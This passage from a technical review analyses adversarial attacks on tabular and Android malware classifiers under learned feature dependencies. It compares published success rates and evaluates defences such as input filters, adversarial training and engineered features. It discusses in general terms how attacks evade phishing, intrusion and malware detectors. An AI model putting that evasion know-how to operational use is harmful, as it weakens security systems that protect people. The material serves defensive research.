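- **Plausibility.** The object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The changes survive any filtering before the model reads the object, such as the removal of code that never runs.

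Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) call the fourth condition "absent artifacts" in a later version of the paper, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*.

A rule set learned from features only partly covers these conditions. In the phishing study, the team checked by hand that the pages could be built and still looked the same. It is more doubtful that the pages meet the fourth condition. In the one altered page the team describes in detail, one of the three feature changes comes from code that never runs, so a detector that removed such code before computing the features would undo that change.

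Changing an object can also alter features that the attack meant to leave alone. Pierazzi and colleagues call these *side-effect features* and write the result as

$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta + \eta$$

where $z'$ is the altered object, $\delta$ is the intended change to the features $x$, and $\eta$ is the side effect. Suppose that a page has ten links, of which four are external and three are empty, and that an attack calls for 50 per cent external links. Adding two external links gives six out of 12, which is the right share. But the share of empty links falls from 30 to 25 per cent, although the attack didn't ask for this. The side effect may push the model's score in either direction. This is a particular risk for CaFA's attack, which stops as soon as the model makes a mistake, so a small side effect may be enough to reverse the result.

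The paper proves two theorems relating the two spaces. The first is that a real attack exists only if some change to the features fools the model and satisfies the true constraints on features, which the paper calls $\Omega$. The second is that a real attack must exist if there is such a change and the attacker can turn every change that $\Omega$ permits into a real object that meets all four conditions, with no side effects. The last requirement roughly holds for images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately, but seldom for programs or web pages.

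An evaluator who uses learned rules replaces $\Omega$ with $T$, so the first theorem no longer applies unless $T$ is complete. Even if no compliant change fools the model, a real attack may exist among the genuine records that $T$ wrongly rejects. The bank rules reject 11.7 per cent of genuine records, so a failed attack under them doesn't prove that the model is safe. A successful attack wouldn't be conclusive even if $T$ were perfectly sound, because soundness guarantees only that some real object has the altered features, not that the attacker can turn the original object into that one while keeping it useful.

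Attackers can avoid these difficulties by altering the object first and then computing its features. Pierazzi and colleagues did this with Android malware and evaded a well-known detector and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average. But attackers have to design such an attack separately for each kind of object, whereas CaFA needs only a table of features.

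## How much harder do attacks become?

Published results range from almost no effect to the loss of more than half of an attack's successes, partly because teams use different baselines. Suppose that PGD fools a model on all 100 records, but only 20 of the altered records comply with the rules. A solver then repairs the others, and 60 records end up both compliant and misclassified. Enforcing the rules has lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 60% if every original success counts, but tripled it from 20% to 60% if only compliant records count.

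### Above 95 per cent in 2020

Sheatsley and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments in 2020. They trained five small neural networks, each on a different fifth of the NSL-KDD intrusion data, and tried to get them to classify malicious flows as benign. They used the Adaptive JSMA, an attack that changes one feature at a time and restricts each flow to the features its protocol allows.

For one of the five models, the team started with 11,272 test flows. It excluded 4,856 benign flows and 2,532 malicious flows that the model already classified as benign, which left 3,884 to attack. The attack succeeded on nearly all of them and changed about four of the 123 columns on average. Because success rates were above 95 per cent, the team concluded that constraints don't appear to make a domain robust.

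Two things weaken this conclusion. The team compared its network models with image classifiers, on which the attack did about equally well, and not with the same network models attacked without the protocol rules, so the 95 per cent has no baseline without the rules. The target was also weak, since it missed 39 per cent of the malicious flows before anyone altered them.

The protocol rules did so little because they only list the columns each protocol allows. In nearly all the altered flows, the attack switched the service to IRC, an old chat protocol, and raised a count of file accesses. Both values occur mostly in benign traffic in this dataset, and the rules don't stop an attacker from using them. The team then applied one fixed set of changes to flows the attack had not seen. Changing just three features this way sometimes fooled the model on more than 80 per cent of the test inputs.

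A further experiment limited the attacker to a random subset of the 41 original features. The team tried 55,723 subsets on the 317 malicious flows that a new model classified most confidently, which gave 17.7 million altered records. The success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled only about 12 features, and was slightly under 50 per cent with five.

The experiment removed features from the attacker's control but did not tie the remaining ones to each other any more tightly, so it does not establish Sheatsley and colleagues' inference that stricter constraints would make little difference. An attacker who controls five independent columns has five free choices. If one column must equal the sum of the other four, the attacker has four free choices and can't change any column alone.

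### Up to 34 per cent of accuracy restored in 2021

A year later, Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that constraints do add robustness. This time they used clauses from Valiant's algorithm instead of the protocol rules and cut the tables to 10 or 11 features. They also counted an attack as successful if it produced any wrong class, not only "benign". Their main attack was PGD.

Up to 82 per cent of the adversarial records PGD generated violated at least one clause. When the DPLL solver repaired these records, the model's accuracy rose by as much as 34 per cent (apparently percentage points), with the largest rise on the phishing data.

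The size of this rise depends on the team's decision to count a record as correctly classified if it still broke a clause after the repair. This makes sense if impossible records would be filtered out before reaching the model. But it means that accuracy can rise even if the model classifies the remaining records no better. Suppose PGD makes the model misclassify 100 records, and the solver repairs 60 of them but the model still misclassifies those 60. The other 40 remain impossible and count as correct, so accuracy rises from zero to 40 per cent.

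Something close to this seems to have happened. Ben-Tov and colleagues report that, in the 2021 results for PGD on the phishing data, 25 per cent of the records complied before the repair and 60 per cent afterwards, and that 60 per cent both complied and fooled the model. By these figures, the model misclassified every compliant record, and all of its remaining accuracy came from records the solver had failed to repair. But Sheatsley and colleagues report that after a few attack steps the solver repaired most records and the model then classified many of them correctly, so the convention doesn't explain everything.

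### A stronger attack under the same kind of rules

Ben-Tov and colleagues disputed the 2021 conclusion by running better attacks under clauses of the same kind. These are the results on the phishing data, in per cent:

| Attack | Compliant before repair | Compliant after | Compliant and misclassified after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, as reported in 2021 | 25 | 60 | 60 |
| CSP, as reported in 2021 | 80 | 100 | 60 |
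| PGD of 2021, reimplemented | 2.8 | 89.4 | 32.4 |
| PGD, tuned | 3.3 | 100 | 67.1 |
| CaFA | 77.7 | 100 | 87.6 |

CaFA reached a feasible success rate of 87.6 per cent, compared with the 60 per cent reported before. The team attributes the higher rate to scaling each step to the column's range and using a solver that changes as few features as possible. On the bank data, CaFA reached 87.8 per cent, while PGD with the same solver reached 26.9 per cent. On the income data, the rates were 83.2 and 51.2 per cent.

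The third row should be read with caution because Sheatsley and colleagues had not published their code, so Ben-Tov's team rebuilt the PGD variant from its description. The rebuilt version succeeded on 32.4 per cent of records, compared with the published 60 per cent. That gap is as large as the one between the published 60 per cent and CaFA's 87.6. Comparisons within Ben-Tov's experiments, such as 67.1 against 87.6 per cent, are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons between the two papers.

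On the bank data, the repair lowered PGD's feasible success rate from 54.3 per cent without the rules to 26.9 per cent. This is odd, because the solver doesn't need to change a record that already satisfies every clause. But plain PGD also produces fractional counts and invalid one-hot codes, which the solver has to correct, and those corrections probably undid many of the successes.

CaFA's results show that these particular clauses hardly hinder a good attack. The real dependencies of the domain might hinder it more, because clauses of this kind are very permissive. On the bank data, Ben-Tov's team found that such clauses reject only about 8 per cent of records altered to break a known rule.

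### What stricter rules do

The team's main experiments used the 5,000 mined limits instead, which reject about 75 per cent of such records on the bank data. The targets were neural networks with five hidden layers, and each figure averages three runs on 1,000 test records. This table shows TabPGD before and after the solver's repair, in per cent:

| Dataset | Stage | Misclassified | Compliant | Both |
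|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | before | 99.8 | 19.4 | 19.3 |
| | after | 78.5 | 88.5 | 67.0 |
| Bank marketing | before | 77.1 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| | after | 54.5 | 56.7 | 28.4 |
| Income | before | 86.6 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| | after | 72.6 | 54.0 | 32.5 |

Attack success rates on the three datasets are 99.8, 77.1 and 86.6 per cent if the rules are ignored. Enforcing the rules lowers them to 67.0, 28.4 and 32.5 per cent, drops of 33, 49 and 54 percentage points. Still, the repair roughly doubled or tripled the feasible success rate on all three datasets.

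The table also shows where the repaired attacks fail. Out of 1,000 phishing records, about 215 satisfy the rules after the repair but are classified correctly, either because the repair undid the attack or because the attack had never worked. Only 115 still break a rule, compared with 433 out of 1,000 on the bank data and 460 out of 1,000 on the income data. A solver allowed to change more features, or to change them further, might find valid versions of these records, some of which would fool the model.

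Ben-Tov and colleagues then varied the number of rules on the bank data and scored each rule set with F1, which combines soundness and completeness. CaFA succeeded on about 78 per cent of records when F1 was 13 per cent, and on about 30 per cent when F1 was 80 per cent. Success also fell as F1 rose on the phishing data.

This largely settles the dispute. On the bank data, Valiant's clauses have an F1 of about 15 per cent, and CaFA succeeds 87.8 per cent of the time under them. Its success rate is fairly close to that, at 78 per cent, under a small set of denial constraints with about the same F1. The form of the rules seems to matter less than how much they forbid. Sheatsley and colleagues were right that constraints can make attacks much harder, although their own rules and attacks were poor evidence for it. Ben-Tov and colleagues were right that those particular rules do not make attacks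 much harder.

The fall from 78 to 30 per cent still does not isolate the effect of real dependencies, because the rule sets also rejected more genuine records as they grew, from under 1 per cent to nearly 12 per cent. False rules could account for more than 12 of the 48 points, because the 12 per cent figure is for ordinary records. Altered records lie closer to the edges of the data, where a false limit is more likely to exclude something possible. The share of valid attacks wrongly rejected could therefore be much higher, but nobody has measured it.

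### Attackers who lack the rules

Mining rules takes data, and some attackers won't have any. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore ran the attacks a second time without access to the mined rules and scored the results with the same rule set as before. The table gives feasible success rates without and with access, in per cent:

| Attack | Phishing | Bank marketing | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPGD | 19.3 → 67.0 | 9.9 → 28.4 | 16.3 → 32.5 |
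| TabPGD with CWL0 | 47.4 → 58.5 | 16.0 → 27.3 | 20.4 → 32.4 |
| MoEvA2 | 38.7 → 43.5 | 8.4 → 8.8 | 18.4 → 20.5 |
| PGD, rules enforced by solver | 0.3 → 2.3 | 4.9 → 14.1 | 3.5 → 8.5 |
| PGD, rules as penalties (C-PGD) | 0.3 → 3.4 | 4.9 → 10.9 | 3.5 → 25.4 |

Plain PGD almost never produces a possible record by accident. An attacker can partly make up for not knowing the rules by changing only a few features. CWL0, the extension that freezes the least useful features, more than doubles TabPGD's success on phishing pages when the attacker doesn't know the rules. When the attacker knows them, CWL0 makes no difference on the income data and lowers success by about nine points on the phishing data.

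MoEvA2, the genetic algorithm, gains little from the rules on any dataset. It does fairly well without them on the phishing data, where its successful records change fewer than two features on average. When neither attack used the rules, MoEvA2 beat CaFA against TabNet models on two of the three datasets, by 33.5 to 30.0 per cent on phishing and 27.2 to 22.0 per cent on income. When both used them, CaFA led by 44.1 to 37.3 per cent on phishing and 43.7 to 30.7 per cent on income.

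Under Valiant's permissive clauses, lack of access weakens the attack much less. Without access, CaFA still reached 77.7 per cent on the phishing data, 68.2 on the bank data and 79.9 on the income data, between 3 and 20 points below its results with access.

Even the attacker "without access" knows the model's parameters and every column's type and permitted range. The "with access" setup also favors the attacker, who enforces exactly the rules that the evaluator uses for scoring. A real attacker would mine a different sample and get somewhat different rules, and the system under attack would obey the true dependencies, which neither side knows in full. In the small study of real phishing pages, adding the mined rules to the attack brought no visible benefit. None of these experiments tests an attacker whose rules differ from the evaluator's, which is probably the most common case.

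### Results with equations and hand-written rules

Nishad and colleagues tested CAP, their attack with adaptive weights, on five datasets whose rules come from different places. The datasets cover two water plants (SWaT and WADI), medical devices (IoMT), network traffic (IDS) and loans (LCLD). The perturbation budget was an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.4. These are the feasible success rates in per cent after 300 iterations:

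| Dataset | Rules | PGD | MoEvA2 | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | learned | 32.8 | 89.0 | 91.2 |
| WADI | learned | 1.0 | 3.8 | 25.6 |
| IoMT | learned and known | 12.6 | 95.2 | 97.8 |
| IDS | known | 2.2 | 63.4 | 83.8 |
| LCLD | known | 0.0 | 19.4 | 45.2 |

PGD has no access to the rules, so its column again shows how badly an uninformed attacker does. But the table doesn't show how much the rules lower CAP's success rate, because it omits the rate without them.

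It also doesn't show that learned rules are weaker or stronger than known ones. Both water plants have the same kind of constraint, a one-sided limit on a weighted sum, but CAP succeeds on 91 per cent of records at one plant and 26 per cent at the other. The difference must come from something else, such as the model, the number of features (51 against 123) or how far normal records lie from the model's decision boundary. On SWaT, even PGD satisfies the limit and fools the model on a third of the records, since a one-sided limit is easy to satisfy by accident.

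The team also looked for universal perturbations, where one fixed change has to work for every record. After learning from 400 records, CAP's universal change succeeded on these shares of 3,000 unseen ones:

| | LCLD | IDS | IoMT | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP, one change for all records | 2.9 | 58.3 | 75.4 | 49.6 | 12.2 |
| Older universal attack without rules | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

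The low figure for loans is probably due to the form of the rules. Making the same change to every record can preserve a linear equation in all of them. For example, adding 10 to both total bytes and bytes in keeps "total equals in plus out" true for any flow. The same approach fails for the formula for a loan's monthly installment, because the installment has to change by an amount that depends on the loan's term. At 1 per cent interest a month, borrowing 1,000 more raises the installment by about 33 over 36 months but by about 22 over 60 months.

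These universal attacks start from normal records, so an attack succeeds when the model raises a false alarm. The studies of phishing pages and malicious flows mostly measure how often the model misses malicious inputs, so their success rates aren't directly comparable with these.

### Why the numbers differ so much

It helps to separate the attack from the thing it is supposed to measure. Fix a model, a budget and a rule set $T$, and let $V(T)$ be the share of records that some permitted change would turn into a compliant, misclassified record:

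$$V(T) = \frac{|\{x : \text{some } \delta \text{ within the budget gives } f(x+\delta)\neq y \text{ and } x+\delta \models T\}|}{\text{number of records}}$$

Adding rules to $T$ can never raise $V(T)$, since any record that satisfies the longer list also satisfies the shorter one. In this sense, constraints never make attacks easier. But nobody observes $V(T)$ directly. If an attack succeeds on 30 per cent of records, $V(T)$ is at least 30 per cent, and the remaining records may be safe or may have adversarial examples that the attack missed.

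**Search effort** alone can greatly change an attack's success rate. Nishad and colleagues kept the model, rules and budget the same but reran MoEvA2 with ten times the population and about twice the iterations. Its success rate rose from 19.4 to 69.4 per cent on the loan data and from 3.8 to 28.0 per cent on WADI. CAP, which had easily beaten MoEvA2 on the loan data in the shorter run, reached only 56.6 per cent there with the same number of iterations. If the team had tested only MoEvA2, and only in the shorter runs, the rules would have looked like an excellent defence.

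In the botnet results of Simonetto and colleagues, which are more extreme still, C-PGD failed on every flow and MoEvA2 succeeded on every one. A combined attack such as CAA therefore gives a better lower bound on $V(T)$ than either of its parts. Results from CAPGD, CAA and the *TabularBench* benchmark are good evidence that weak attacks exaggerate robustness, but they don't measure the effect of learned rules because all three use rules that people wrote.

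**Budgets** also differ. After 35 steps, the PGD attack of Sheatsley and colleagues can move a continuous feature by up to 0.35 of its scale. TabPGD can move one by up to 0.033, and the solver may add about as much again. Ben-Tov's plain PGD had a norm bound of 100, which hardly limits it. In MoEvA2's successful phishing records, the largest change to a feature averaged 0.20, six times TabPGD's limit. CAP's budget limits the combined change across features. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.4 allows one feature to move by 0.4 or 16 features to move by 0.1 each. A larger budget raises $V(T)$, and the universal version of CAP succeeded more often as its budget grew from 0.1 to 0.4.

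**Some records break the learned rules before the attack begins.** About 5 per cent of the phishing test records, 12 per cent of the bank records and 15 per cent of the income records violate the 5,000 mined limits. An attack that starts from such a record must fool the model and also make the record satisfy the rules, even though nothing is wrong with the original record. If it can't do both, the evaluator counts the model as having withstood the attack. Sheatsley and colleagues avoided this in 2021 by learning their clauses from the test records too, so every attack started from a record that satisfied them.

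The same starting point can also inflate a success rate. Ben-Tov and colleagues define success as the share of all test records that are misclassified after the attack, which doesn't exclude records the model already got wrong. Their bank model errs on 11 per cent of unaltered records. If the attacked sample included these, an attack that changed nothing would have a feasible success rate of roughly 10 per cent, because about 88 per cent of the errors would also comply. Whether the sample included them matters for the bank data, where several attacks score around 10 per cent or below. It matters much less for the phishing data, where the model errs on about 5 per cent of records.

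An attack's success also depends on the model. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* applies CaFA to the same three tables and compares a neural network with two kernel machines, which classify a record by its similarity to the training records. Across images and tables together, it concludes that kernel machines lose accuracy more gradually than ordinarily trained neural networks as the budget grows. The gap reaches 40 percentage points in tasks with more than two classes, which must be image tasks because all three tables have two classes. The experiment varies the model but not the type of attack, so it can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the model. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* doesn't enforce dependencies, so its success rates are ordinary ones, which can be much higher than feasible rates. On the phishing table above, the ordinary rate was 99.8 per cent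 and the feasible rate was 19.3 per cent.

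## How can defenders use learned dependencies?

The learned dependencies that make an attack realistic can also protect the model. A defender can reject records that violate them, train the model on altered records that satisfy them, or build them into the model's input features.

### Rejecting inputs that break the rules

A filter can check every record against the rule set before the classifier sees it, but it will also reject some honest users. The 5,000 limits mined from the bank data accept 88.3 per cent of genuine records, so the filter rejects the other 11.7 per cent. If a bank receives 100,000 records and 100 of them are attacks, the filter raises about 11,700 false alarms. Even if it catches every attack, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Valiant's more permissive clauses would reject fewer than 1 per cent of genuine records, but they hardly hinder CaFA.

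Ben-Tov and colleagues assume that the attacker has sample data and can mine rules from it. If the attacker and the defender have the same rules, every record that the attacker's solver repairs also passes the filter. The feasible success rate is therefore how often an attack gets past both the filter and the model. For TabPGD on the bank data, that rate was 28.4 per cent when the attack used the rules and 9.9 per cent when it did not, compared with 77.1 per cent against the model alone.

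Bostani's team tested a filter with learned dependencies on DREBIN, a widely used Android malware detector. Genuine apps break some of the learned rules, so the filter allows exceptions. It computes the share of an app's features that appear with all their perfect partners and at least one companion from the same tree, and flags the app if this share is below 92 per cent. The test used 5,000 harmless apps, 1,000 malware apps, and versions of the malware to which an attack had added up to 30 features:

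| Attack | Altered apps flagged | Unaltered apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GenDroid (genetic search) | 97.5% | 6.9% |
| ShadowDroid (copies the detector first) | 95.2% | 4.3% |
| Grosse attack (gradients) | 75.4% | 6.9% |

Small changes are harder to detect because the filter scores the whole app. Suppose an app has 50 features, all of which satisfy the rules. If an attack adds 30 features and 13 of them comply, 63 of the app's 80 features (79 per cent) satisfy the rules, and the filter flags the app. If the attack adds five features and two comply, 52 of 55 (95 per cent) satisfy the rules, and the app passes.

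All three attacks in the table ignore the dependencies. PiAttack, the Android attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, inserts code from real apps and produces malware that still runs. Bostani's team tested whether the filter could tell PiAttack's feasible apps from PGD's infeasible ones, and counted accepting the feasible apps as correct. A filter that works as intended therefore lets through the malware that poses the greatest threat.

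### Training on compliant examples

Adversarial training adds altered records with their true labels to the training data. With a rule set, the defender looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] \quad\text{where } \mathrm{Cost}(\delta)\leq B \text{ and } x+\delta\models T$$

The inner part is an attack that looks for the compliant change that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the model to lower the average loss on the changed records. Without $T$, the model also learns to resist records that no attacker could submit, and may train on too few feasible ones.

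Repairing these records with a solver would slow training. The model changes after every batch, so the attack must produce new examples throughout training. Bostani's team trained on about 11,000 malware apps for 100 rounds and altered half of them in each round, producing about 550,000 examples. If a solver needed one second for each, the repairs alone would take more than six days. A graphics processor can compute gradients for a whole batch at once, but CaFA repairs records one at a time and may call its solver several times for each. Many repaired records also no longer fool the model, so training on them helps less.

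The team avoids the solver by looking up each added feature's partners and companions and adding those too. It trained four neural networks this way, each with a different set of app features, and attacked them with PiAttack. The table shows the percentage of altered malware apps that each network still detected. The non-uniform method lets PGD make larger changes to features that correlate more strongly with the label. The last three figures in the first column are calculated from the gains the team reports.

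| Features | PGD without rules | Non-uniform PGD | PGD with learned dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 83.4 | 88.0 | 92.7 |
| DroidAPIMiner | 25.4 | 43.3 | 59.9 |
| RAMDA | 53.5 | 62.4 | 73.5 |
| R-PackDroid | 20.4 | 25.4 | 28.5 |

The learned dependencies helped in all four cases, although PiAttack still evaded the last network more than 70 per cent of the time. On DREBIN, the evasion rate fell from 48.4 per cent without any defence to 7.3 per cent. Most of that improvement, 32 of 41 percentage points, came from adversarial training without rules. The defence didn't reduce DREBIN's detection of unaltered malware, but it lowered the detection rates of the other three networks by 2.1 to 2.4 percentage points.

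The attack used in training can matter more than whether its examples obey the learned dependencies. When the team replaced PGD with Sparse-RS, a random search limited to 100 queries, the DREBIN network detected 59.9 per cent of PiAttack's apps with learned dependencies and 52.0 per cent without. Training on impossible examples from PGD protected the network much better than training on compliant examples from Sparse-RS, the weaker attack.

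The team also compared compliant feature vectors with real modified apps. It generated the examples once, added them to the training data and retrained a simpler, linear version of DREBIN. During retraining, PiAttack could use only some of its code snippets. The last two columns show how many altered apps the detector caught when the attack used those same snippets and when it could use all of them:

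| Examples added | Time | Same snippets | All snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 real apps | 110,543 s | 95.6% | 5.0% |
| 500 vectors without rules | 187 s | 83.2% | 14.8% |
| 500 compliant vectors | 224 s | 94.2% | 20.8% |
| About 10,000 vectors without rules | 952 s | 85.4% | 37.4% |
| About 10,000 compliant vectors | 1,559 s | 100.0% | 82.9% |

Bostani and colleagues report a 77.9 per cent improvement in robustness and training up to 70 times faster than with real apps, but these figures compare about 10,000 vectors with 500 apps. With 500 of each, the vectors' advantage is only 15.8 percentage points, though retraining is nearly 500 times faster. This speed makes it practical to use 10,000 vectors, whereas producing 10,000 real apps would take about 26 days at the measured 221 seconds each. The dependencies themselves account for the rise from 37.4 to 82.9 per cent in the last two rows.

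Rules learned from old apps also work less well on newer ones. On apps released between 2020 and 2022, the DREBIN network trained with learned dependencies still detected more altered malware than the next-best defence (80.2 per cent against 77.4 per cent). But its accuracy on unaltered apps fell from 96.3 to 85.2 per cent, a larger drop than the undefended network's, which was from 96.4 to 89.1 per cent.

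Defenders may not always need realistic examples. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) examined text classification, botnet detection and malware classification. It found that unrealistic examples, which take less compute to generate, can harden a model against realistic attacks, but only under specific conditions. The DREBIN results are consistent with this, since training without rules gave most of the protection there. The 2022 paper compares realistic examples with unrealistic ones, so it doesn't test whether learned rules work as well as hand-written ones.

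Most evidence from ordinary tables involves hand-written rules. On LCLD, a loan dataset in *TabularBench*, the neural network STG correctly classified 52.6 per cent of records attacked with CAA. After adversarial training, it classified 81.5 per cent correctly, according to *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025).

### Changing the examples a model reads

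Djilani's team studied large models pretrained on synthetic tables. Such a model classifies a new loan using a set of earlier loans and their outcomes, without further training. On LCLD, two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, classified only 8.5 and 10.2 per cent of attacked records correctly.

The team's defence changes the model's context but not its parameters. It attacks records in the context and gradually replaces the originals with the altered versions, which keep their true labels. For example, if an attack makes a risky loan look safe, the context can include a similar altered loan still labelled as risky. The defence raised the score on LCLD from 9.9 to as much as 41.2 per cent, about half of what STG reached with adversarial training. Adjusting the model's parameters on altered records helped less.

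The attacker in these tests could read the context and had a larger perturbation budget than the defender used (0.5 against 0.3). However, the score counts only records from one class, so a model that assigned every record to that class would score 100 per cent. A defender should therefore also check how often the new context causes false alarms.

The defence used hand-written rules, and replacing them with learned rules would be hard. Djilani and colleagues ruled out CaFA because it relies on FastADC, which makes it inapplicable to datasets with too many constraints, such as theirs. Their datasets have 28 to 186 features, while the tables in CaFA's experiments had 10 to 13 columns.

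### Adding dependencies on purpose

A defender can also create new dependencies. Simonetto and colleagues add yes-or-no features, each computed from two existing ones. With $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$ for the average values of two features in the training data, the new feature is

$$f_e(x) = (\hat f_1 \leq x_1) \oplus (\hat f_2 \leq x_2)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two is true". Suppose the average loan is 15,000 and the average income is 70,000. An applicant who earns 60,000 and asks for 14,500 is below both averages, so $f_e$ is 0. If an attack raises the loan to 15,500, exactly one value is above average, so $f_e$ must become 1. Leaving $f_e$ at 0 makes the record impossible, while changing it to 1 gives the model a second altered feature, which may push its score back towards the correct class.

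People chose these rules, but the rules can't reject a genuine record, because the defender's own software computes the new feature. The team combined only the most important features that an attacker can change, and kept the number of new features below a quarter of the original number. A table with 28 features would get six new ones, one for each pair among four features.

The next table gives the success rates, in per cent, of the genetic attack MoEvA2. "Retraining" means adding compliant examples that MoEvA2 generated from the training data.

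| Model and data | No defence | Retraining | Added features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, loans | 97.5 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 77.4 |
| Neural network, botnet | 100.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | not tested |
| Random forest, loans | 41.5 | 3.9 | 19.7 | 0.8 |
| Random forest, botnet | 5.4 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| Random forest, malware | 39.3 | 37.7 | 28.5 | 29.0 |
| Random forest, phishing | 31.9 | 22.1 | 21.0 | 15.9 |

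Added features lowered the attacks' success rate in five of the six cases. But the loan network remained easy to fool even with both defences. Either defence alone almost fully protected the botnet network.

The attacker in these tests knows the added formulas. An attack can leave $f_e$ unchanged by keeping both features on the same side of their averages or by moving both across at once. It can also recompute $f_e$ after each step, so that the record automatically satisfies the rule. The new features reduced the success of C-PGD, the gradient attack, from 9.9 per cent to zero because C-PGD could no longer satisfy the constraints. The formula gives C-PGD no useful gradient, but recomputing the feature would remove that obstacle.

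The way the experiment measures changes may also exaggerate the benefit. Every feature runs from 0 to 1, so switching $f_e$ alone changes the record by an $\ell_2$ distance of 1. If the budget is smaller than that and counts changes to the new features, the attack can't switch any of them. A real loan applicant has no such limit, because the bank's software updates $f_e$ automatically.

### Merging features that belong together

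Bostani's dissertation uses learned dependencies to merge features. The optimum-path forest sorts DREBIN's features into groups, and the detector reads one yes-or-no value for each group:

$$l_i = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} > \vartheta, \qquad s = \sum_{j \in \text{group } i} w_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if the app has feature $j$, the weight $w_j$ is the strength of that feature's path in the forest, and $\vartheta$ is a threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, $s$ must exceed about 0.85 to switch the group on. Two features with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 are enough together, but neither is enough alone. So an attacker must often add several related features to change one input of the model.

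Bostani compared this detector with the original linear DREBIN and with Sec-SVM, a version that spreads its weights over more features. The table gives the percentage of altered malware that each detector caught. "Transferred" attacks targeted the original DREBIN, and "direct" attacks targeted the detector in that row. EvadeDroid also inserts code from real apps, but it uses only the detector's labels and was limited to ten queries per app.

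| Detector | PiAttack, transferred | PiAttack, direct | EvadeDroid, transferred | EvadeDroid, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| Sec-SVM | 97.6 | 6.6 | 72.1 | 31.9 |
| Merged features | 97.9 | 13.8 | 94.6 | 87.0 |

The merged features almost completely stop attacks designed for another model. But when the attacker knows the groups and the detector's parameters, PiAttack evades detection 86 per cent of the time. To do so, it must add about 86 features per app instead of nine. The defence also lowers the detection rate for unaltered malware from 87.2 to 77.5 per cent.

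Android researchers now test defences separately on feature vectors and on real apps. *DeepTrust* (2025), which presents a malware detector designed under the rules of a 2025 competition, describes a benchmark with one track for altered feature vectors and another for modified apps.

*More Is Never Less* (2026) proposes using monotone learning instead of dependency rules to defend against attacks that only add features. In a monotone detector, an extra feature can never lower the malware score, so inserting harmless code doesn't help the attacker, whether or not the modified app satisfies any dependency. But the detector can't treat any feature as evidence that an app is benign, and the guarantee doesn't cover attacks that remove or disguise features.
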